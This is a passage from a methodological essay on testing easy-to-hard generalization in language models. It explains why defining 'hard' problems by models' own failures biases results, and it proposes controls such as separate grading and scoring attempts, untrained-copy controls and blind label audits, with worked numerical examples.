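| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

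Human difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own in every row, so the earlier result wasn't only due to the change of dataset. But the gap is wider for words (0.25 to 0.49) than for activations (0.21 to 0.43), so the wording reveals much of what makes human difficulty predictable. Each contest has its own style and topics, and a probe that recognised the contest could rank many problems correctly from that alone. Measuring the correlations within a single contest would show how much of the predictability doesn't depend on recognising the contest.

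The correlations in the own-success column fall as GPT-OSS-20B reasons more, partly because of ties. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave the model five attempts per problem, so the problems it solved all five times are tied, and no prediction can rank them meaningfully. In a hypothetical case where it solved 45% of the problems every time with low reasoning and 70% with high reasoning, the best possible rank correlation would drop from about 0.95 to 0.81. That would explain about half of the actual fall from 0.58 to 0.40. But the probe also did worse on a test that these ties don't affect. Given one problem that the model solved by majority vote and one that it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 79% of the time with low reasoning and 69% with high reasoning.

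The correlation between the probe's predictions of difficulty for the model and human difficulty also fell as reasoning increased, from about 0.65 to 0.45. Part of this drop may be noise, because a less accurate probe would correlate less with anything. But at every setting, the probe predicted the model's majority-vote failures better than the human ratings did.

Across the same settings, GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote accuracy on the contest problems rose from 60% to 84%. A hard set chosen by students' success rates would therefore include many problems that this model already solves. That leaves little room for training to improve accuracy and makes SGR unstable.

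### Minutes of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on solve time. The researchers, mainly at the AI evaluation organisation METR, timed skilled professionals on most of about 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They gave the same tasks to models released between 2019 and 2025. They were wary of benchmarks made of problems that current models fail, because choosing problems this way biases the comparison between models and people.

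Their formula looks like the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The human time t takes the place of difficulty in the Rasch model, and the model's time horizon h takes the place of ability. A model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people as long as its horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues measured difficulty on people instead of estimating it from the models' answers, as the Rasch model does, so the method doesn't force models to fail on long tasks.

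Models fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. The logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation in models' average success. For o3, the strongest model in the study, the 50% horizon, meaning the human time for tasks it completes half the time, was 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones, so by the formula o3 would succeed on about 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour ones.

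The fit is so good partly because the range of task lengths is so wide. Success also drops suddenly between tasks of under a minute and longer ones. These two groups come from different collections, so some of the trend may reflect the kind of task rather than its length. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. Among tasks of equal length, models do worse on "messier" ones, such as those where the situation changes as the model works.

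Measured times are scarcer for long tasks. The seven research-engineering tasks all have a fixed rating of eight hours, and 21 others have researchers' estimates instead of timings. On the two collections that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and only successful attempts count towards a task's time. People who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up, so the recorded times probably understate how long hard tasks take.

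Solve times also depend on who is timed. On a set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An issue that takes a maintainer 10 minutes would take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours, so a half-hour cut-off would class it as easy or hard depending on which group was timed. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

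Kwa and colleagues didn't train models on short tasks and test them on long ones, and no published easy-to-hard experiment seems to have split its problems by human solve time. Hase and colleagues list four possible meanings of "hard" besides solve time: the problem requires specialist training, solvers are unsure of their own answers, equally expert people disagree, or finding the answer takes a costly procedure such as an experiment.

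Nobody seems to have used solve time, and one reason may be the hours of human work it requires. Kwa and colleagues' participants worked for 2,529 hours, or about 17 hours for each task that people attempted. With shorter problems, timing five people on each of 1,000 three-minute problems would take only 250 hours, enough for an experiment the size of most of those described so far.

### Response times and reasoning length

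Researchers might hope to count the tokens a model writes before it answers instead of timing people. Several studies have found that token counts and human response times are related. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on questions that ask which explanation is more plausible. Longer questions take people longer to read (the correlation between length and response time was 0.67), so the researchers first removed the effect of length. GPT-OSS-120B still wrote more on the questions that people answered slowly.

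The link also appears in models that don't reason at length. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), models on average separated the possible answers less clearly on logic problems that people took longer to answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examines reasoning effort in content moderation decisions, and warns that such correlations don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

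Reasoning length would still be a poor substitute for solve time in an easy-to-hard experiment. It is measured on a model, so using it to choose the test problems would make the difficulty model-derived again. It also reflects more than the model's own trouble with a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, including problems well within its own ability.

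Human response time has a similar weakness. Splitting problems by time would put a long multiplication in the hard set, although people can label it reliably, and a trick question in the easy set if most people answered it wrongly in five seconds.

### Difficulty built into the problem

Researchers can also create problems whose size they control. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides data for training on easy examples and testing on harder ones, including mazes and prefix sums, which are running totals along a list of numbers. Larger mazes and longer lists take more steps, which researchers can tell without anyone attempting the problems. The datasets also include chess puzzles, but their difficulty isn't built in the same way. Kordi and colleagues mention work by Lee and colleagues (2025) on multiplying numbers,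 where the number of digits can also set the size of the problem.

The number of steps in long multiplication grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Two 2-digit numbers need 4 single-digit products, two 4-digit numbers need 16, and two 8-digit numbers need 64. A program can generate these problems with correct answers, which removes label errors and lets researchers measure the hard-to-hard ceiling with as many hard training examples as they like.

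A low score on such problems may show only that errors accumulate over the steps. A model that added perfectly but got 1% of single-digit products wrong, independently of each other, would solve 96% of the 2-digit problems but only 53% of the 8-digit ones. Hard scientific or legal questions are often hard for another reason, such as requiring an idea or a fact that the easier ones don't.

Few real tasks have a size that researchers can set. Kordi and colleagues describe digit multiplication as rather simple, and a program can supply all of its labels with little computation.

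Ding and colleagues describe a compromise called ConsisEval, which pairs an easy question from an existing dataset with a harder one that a person or a program derived from it. This design fixes which question in each pair is harder, and the questions can cover more realistic subjects than mazes. But it orders only the questions within a pair, so it can't place unrelated questions on one scale.

### What school grades and step counts leave out

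A question's grade level depends on the curriculum. If a school system moves electric circuits from seventh grade to fifth, a question about circuits drops two grades without getting easier. An adult may also find a fifth-grade question harder than an eighth-grade one if it asks for a fact they have forgotten. Grade level is therefore only loosely related to whether an adult supervisor could check the answer.

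Step counts for word problems depend on which solution the researcher uses. In one GSM8K problem, Seth gives half of his stickers to Luis, who uses half of those and gives the rest to Kris. Kris keeps 9 and gives the remaining 7 to Rob. A solver can find how many Seth had in three steps, by adding 9 and 7, doubling the result and doubling it again. Another solver might add 9 and 7, notice that 16 is a quarter of the total and multiply by 4, which takes two steps. Either count makes the problem easy under the cut-offs that Hase and colleagues used for GSM8K.

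By Ding and colleagues' model-derived rating, the same problem is harder than 90% of those in GSM8K. All five students who compared it with a question about filling boxes with marbles also said it was harder. The marble question takes two steps, a multiplication and an addition. The shorter solution to the sticker problem also takes two, which makes the problems equally hard by step count. The sticker problem is probably harder because the solver has to work backwards from Kris's stickers to Seth's, which a step count doesn't measure.

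## How to test easy-to-hard generalization without circular difficulty

Human ratings keep models' failures from affecting which problems are selected, but they cost a lot and often measure something other than whether people could label a problem. Researchers will probably keep using models to rate difficulty, which raises three problems that no single precaution addresses: reused chance errors, failures that the rating and evaluated models share (including label errors), and "hard" coming to mean hard for models.

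### Separate attempts for grading and scoring

The easiest precaution is to choose the hard problems using one set of the model's attempts and measure the zero-shot baseline on another. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this kind of split the most straightforward solution to circular analysis. It corrects only for chance errors, because the model's consistent weaknesses and any wrong answer keys affect both sets of attempts.

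Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how much a split can change a result. They reanalysed a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent can open when needed. Each agent had at most three runs per task in each condition. Where an agent had scored at least 80% without skills, adding skills seemed to lower its score by 16.1 points. On runs not used for the selection, the drop was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The scores fell back because they had been selected for success, and scores in a hard set selected for failure would rise for the same reason.

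Splitting the runs doesn't remove real effects. Zhang and Long also selected the cases where skills seemed to do harm. The loss was 56.2 points on the runs used for selection and still 9.9 points on the held-back runs, where the interval excluded zero.

Splitting leaves fewer attempts for selecting hard problems and for scoring the model on them, but cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by using each half for both. In the earlier example of 1,200 problems, the researcher would select the 600 that the untrained model failed on the first attempt and score the second, then select the 600 it failed on the second attempt and score the first. The expected baseline is still 33%, and the two hard sets together cover 800 problems instead of 600. The researcher then averages the trained models' scores over the same two sets. This needs no extra training if the training problems come from a separate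 pool. Zhang and Long did something similar by averaging over 2,000 random splits, though they note that repeated splits reuse the same runs and so aren't new evidence.

Some recent evaluations, though none are easy-to-hard experiments, already use separate measurements for selection and scoring. Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 problems of medium difficulty from a pool of 10,999 after eight attempts at each, then measured the untrained model again with 128 attempts. Some problems turned out to be easier or harder than intended, which reduced statistical power but couldn't create a false gain. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes using ten attempts per question to find benchmarks on which scores had room to change, and leaving those attempts out of the main analysis. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that three winning versions of the software around a model scored 0.316,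 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

Using the same data twice doesn't always invalidate an inference, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues. In principle, a researcher could correct a reused baseline by calculation, but that requires knowing how the model's success rates are distributed. Assuming a uniform distribution would have been badly wrong for Qwen3-8B, for example. Measuring the baseline again in a fresh run is safer and takes little compute compared with training.

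Resampling the original attempts isn't a safe substitute either. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a researcher keeps the better-scoring of two nearly equal candidates, intervals calculated by resampling contain the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should. Many problems also fall close to the cut-off between easy and hard, so resampling may be similarly unreliable there.

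### An untrained copy as a control

A fresh baseline corrects only one number, so researchers can also put an untrained copy of the model through the whole analysis as if they had trained it. This would reveal false gains from other steps, such as picking the best of several saved versions of the model.

Xu and colleagues used such a control and found that a single comparison could be misleading. In their first comparison, every false gain came from a single correct answer, so requiring two seemed to remove the error. Over 110 comparisons, however, the stricter rule still gave a false-gain rate of 5.8%. With four untrained runs, the estimated rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. They needed nine runs to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the estimate from all eleven. Researchers who already evaluate the untrained model at the start of every arm need no extra runs, since five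 repeats each of an easy arm and a hard arm would supply ten.

Zhang and Long used a control that needs no new runs. They tested rules for deciding when an agent should use skills, and three of the rules seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels marking each run as "with skills" or "without skills", which removed any real effect, and the same rules seemed to raise scores by 4.5 to 6.5 points. In an easy-to-hard experiment, researchers could shuffle each problem's attempts between the untrained and easy-trained models, select the hard set again and recalculate the gain. If a gain remained on average, the procedure would be producing it. None of the easy-to-hard studies by Burns, Hase, Sun, Ding, Kordi and their colleagues reports either control.

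Neither control would detect a gain that comes from learning the answer format. To detect such a gain, researchers need training that teaches only the format, such as training on the trivial questions that Hase and colleagues used.

### Rating models from other families

Excluding the evaluated model from the raters keeps its chance errors out of the selection. Excluding its relatives too keeps out quirks specific to its model family, like those that affected the rankings in the experiment by Phang and colleagues.

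With leaderboard data, this would take almost no computation. Kordi and colleagues could recalculate their ratings without any Qwen or Llama variants, then repeat the analysis for the Qwen and Llama models they trained. This would remove many raters, but even 200 independent models would give each problem's success rate a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluated models' baselines then rose on the hardest bin, the increase would roughly measure how much the family quirks had affected the original ratings.

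Kordi et al., Hase et al. and Burns et al. report no such exclusion. It can also be unclear which models are related, because developers often train one company's model on the outputs of another's. And excluding related models doesn't address label errors or misconceptions that all models share.

### A hard-trained arm every time

Training on other hard problems doesn't remove any of the three issues, but it provides a ceiling that helps researchers interpret a low score. The study by Kordi and colleagues lacked this ceiling.

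An arm trained on problems of every level isn't a substitute for one trained on hard problems alone, whose score SGR requires. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of the level 4 MATH problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on levels 1 to 5. The researchers also trained on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, to check that the amount of data didn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that adding hard problems harmed that model, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done after training only on hard problems.

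Researchers should report the three scores as well as the ratio, which is unstable when hard training adds little.

### Checking labels without seeing the models' answers

People have to read the problems to find label errors. These checkers shouldn't see the models' answers, because someone who knows that five models answered 36 may look less carefully for another answer. They also shouldn't know which problems the models failed. One way to do this is to mix 100 hard problems with 100 easy ones, have two people solve each without seeing the answer key, and have a third settle any disagreements. If 10% of the hard set had wrong keys, the estimate of that rate from this sample would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

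The audit should include easy problems for comparison. Auditing only the problems that models fail would find the errors that lower their scores, but would miss cases where a model matched a wrong answer key. Researchers should remove faulty problems before they see the trained models' scores. They should also check the hard training data the same way, because wrong labels there would lower the ceiling, which is the score of models trained on that data.

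This check also gives some evidence of how hard the problems are for people. If both solvers quickly reach the right answer on most of the "hard" problems, the hard set doesn't represent problems that people can't label. Swayamdipta et al. and Kordi et al. looked for label errors among hard examples, but neither study combined a blind check with a measurement of SGR.

### A fixed hard set with a date

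Before training, researchers should publish the list of hard problems, the names and versions of the rating models, the number of attempts and the cut-off. This prevents them from choosing problems after seeing which ones a method solved. It also makes clear what "hard" means, since newer models may solve most of the list.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies the same principle to choosing a smaller set of test problems. It uses past runs to select the problems and only strictly later runs for the evaluation. Fixing a list of problems at an early date isn't enough if the list consists of one model's failures and researchers reuse those failures as its baseline, because they still count chance errors twice.

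When difficulty is built into the problems, models can be useful for checking it afterwards. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defined difficulty by how the reasoning problems were constructed, then confirmed that untrained models generally did worse at higher levels. Defining difficulty before testing the models avoids circularity, as long as nobody drops the levels where models did unexpectedly well.

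### One dataset with two hard sets

Even with all these precautions, a study can answer the wrong question, as the following invented numbers show. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems with correct answer keys. People have tried to label each problem, and rating models unrelated to the evaluated model have tried to solve it. The easy training set contains problems that people can label and the rating models mostly solve. The hard training set mixes the other three kinds, which fail one or both of those conditions. Each cell in the table gives the number of test problems, then the evaluated model's score on them with no training, after easy training and after hard training.

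| | Rating models mostly solve | Rating models mostly fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can label | 400 problems: 90%, 94%, 94% | 200 problems: 20%, 24%, 40% |
| People can't label | 300 problems: 70%, 82%, 84% | 100 problems: 10%, 14%, 20% |

With the same trained models, a researcher can define "hard" by model failure and use the right-hand column, or define it by human difficulty and use the bottom row.

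| Hard set | Problems | No training | Easy training | Hard training | SGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating models mostly fail | 300 | 16.7% | 20.7% | 33.3% | 24% |
| People can't label | 400 | 55.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 77% |

The first researcher would conclude that easy training recovers little of the benefit of hard training, and the second would conclude that it recovers most of the benefit. Neither has made a statistical mistake, but their hard sets share only 100 problems, which have little influence on either result. On the model-derived hard set, hard training adds 50 correct answers, 40 of them on problems that people can label. On the human-derived hard set, it adds 52, 42 of them on problems that the rating models mostly solve.

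Different numbers could have made the model-derived SGR higher instead. How the two SGRs compare in practice depends on how many problems fall in each of the four groups and how training affects them. Hase and colleagues had both kinds of rating for ARC, and Lugoloobi and colleagues had both for contest mathematics, but neither study reports scores for all three arms in each group.

### Matching the hard set to the question

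A test of whether people can supervise a model on problems they can't label should use the whole bottom row, including the problems that models solve. In the example, the easy-trained model gets 65% of the problems in that row right. Keeping only the problems that rating models fail would reduce its score to 14% and leave out three quarters of the problems that the supervisors need help with.

The two cells in the bottom row still need separate scores. SGR is 86% on the problems that rating models mostly solve and 40% on those they mostly fail, so the overall SGR depends on the proportion of each. If the two kinds were equally common, SGR would be 67% and the easy-trained model's accuracy would be 48%.

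The cell where people can label the problems and models fail is the most useful for deciding which problems are worth paying people to label. Training on hard problems doubles the score there, from 20% to 40%, while training on easy problems adds only 4 points. Model failure is a sensible way for someone choosing training data to look for these problems. A researcher studying how training carries over from problems that are easy for models to problems that are hard for them should use the whole right-hand column.

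Some real problems are ones that people can label but models fail. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared people and models on French trivia questions at beginner, confirmed and expert level. On topics unfamiliar to the models, people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models stayed close to random guessing even on beginner questions. The researchers had picked the topics on which models did worst, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection. A model that is already guessing on beginner questions also has little room to do worse on expert ones. But chance errors by the models don't affect the human scores, which show that many of these questions weren't hard for people.

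### When some questions have no answer

People who can't label a problem also can't tell whether the model solves it, so they would need the model to be less confident when it can't answer correctly. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets can't show whether this happens, because they contain only questions that the model can give a well-defined answer to. Restricting the questions in this way is roughly the opposite of selecting problems that the model fails, and it could make easy-to-hard methods look too good.

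To test this, they mixed correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, which they had edited so that none was objectively true or false. Each method used Llama 3.1 70B to give every statement a truth score. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores and political opinions scores in between. The easy-to-hard method was a linear probe fitted to correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Some of the other methods used no correct labels, and others combined the two approaches.

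Canavan and colleagues measured accuracy on the mathematics by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. They measured confidence by comparing how widely the scores varied:

relative confidence = (½ × variance of mathematics scores) / (variance of an equal mixture of both kinds of score)

Relative confidence is 50% if the mathematics and political scores have the same distribution, and 100% if every political opinion gets the average mathematics score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average mathematics and political scores are equal, a relative confidence below 60% means the political scores are at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. A method could therefore be good at judging solutions and almost as confident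 about questions with no right answer as about mathematics.

Low relative confidence doesn't always mean overconfidence, because it also falls when the two average scores differ. One unsupervised method, for instance, mainly separated mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. Political opinions are also a poor stand-in for hard scientific problems, which have right answers. A closer test would use problems that people can't label but whose answers are known from elsewhere, and check whether the model is less confident on those it gets wrong. The bottom row of the two-by-two table describes such a test set.

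### What model-derived difficulty is good for

Difficulty ratings based on a model's attempts are much cheaper than human ratings, because they need only computation and an answer key. Researchers can also repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

Model-derived difficulty scores can also be more precise. MATH has five difficulty levels, but 128 attempts can distinguish a problem that a model solves 5% of the time from one it solves 20% of the time. That difference matters for choosing reinforcement learning problems.

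Model ratings reveal weaknesses that school grades would miss, such as difficulty with a visual counting task that is simple for people. Researchers studying supervision could keep this advantage by first choosing the problems that people can't label, then using model ratings to divide them into smaller groups.
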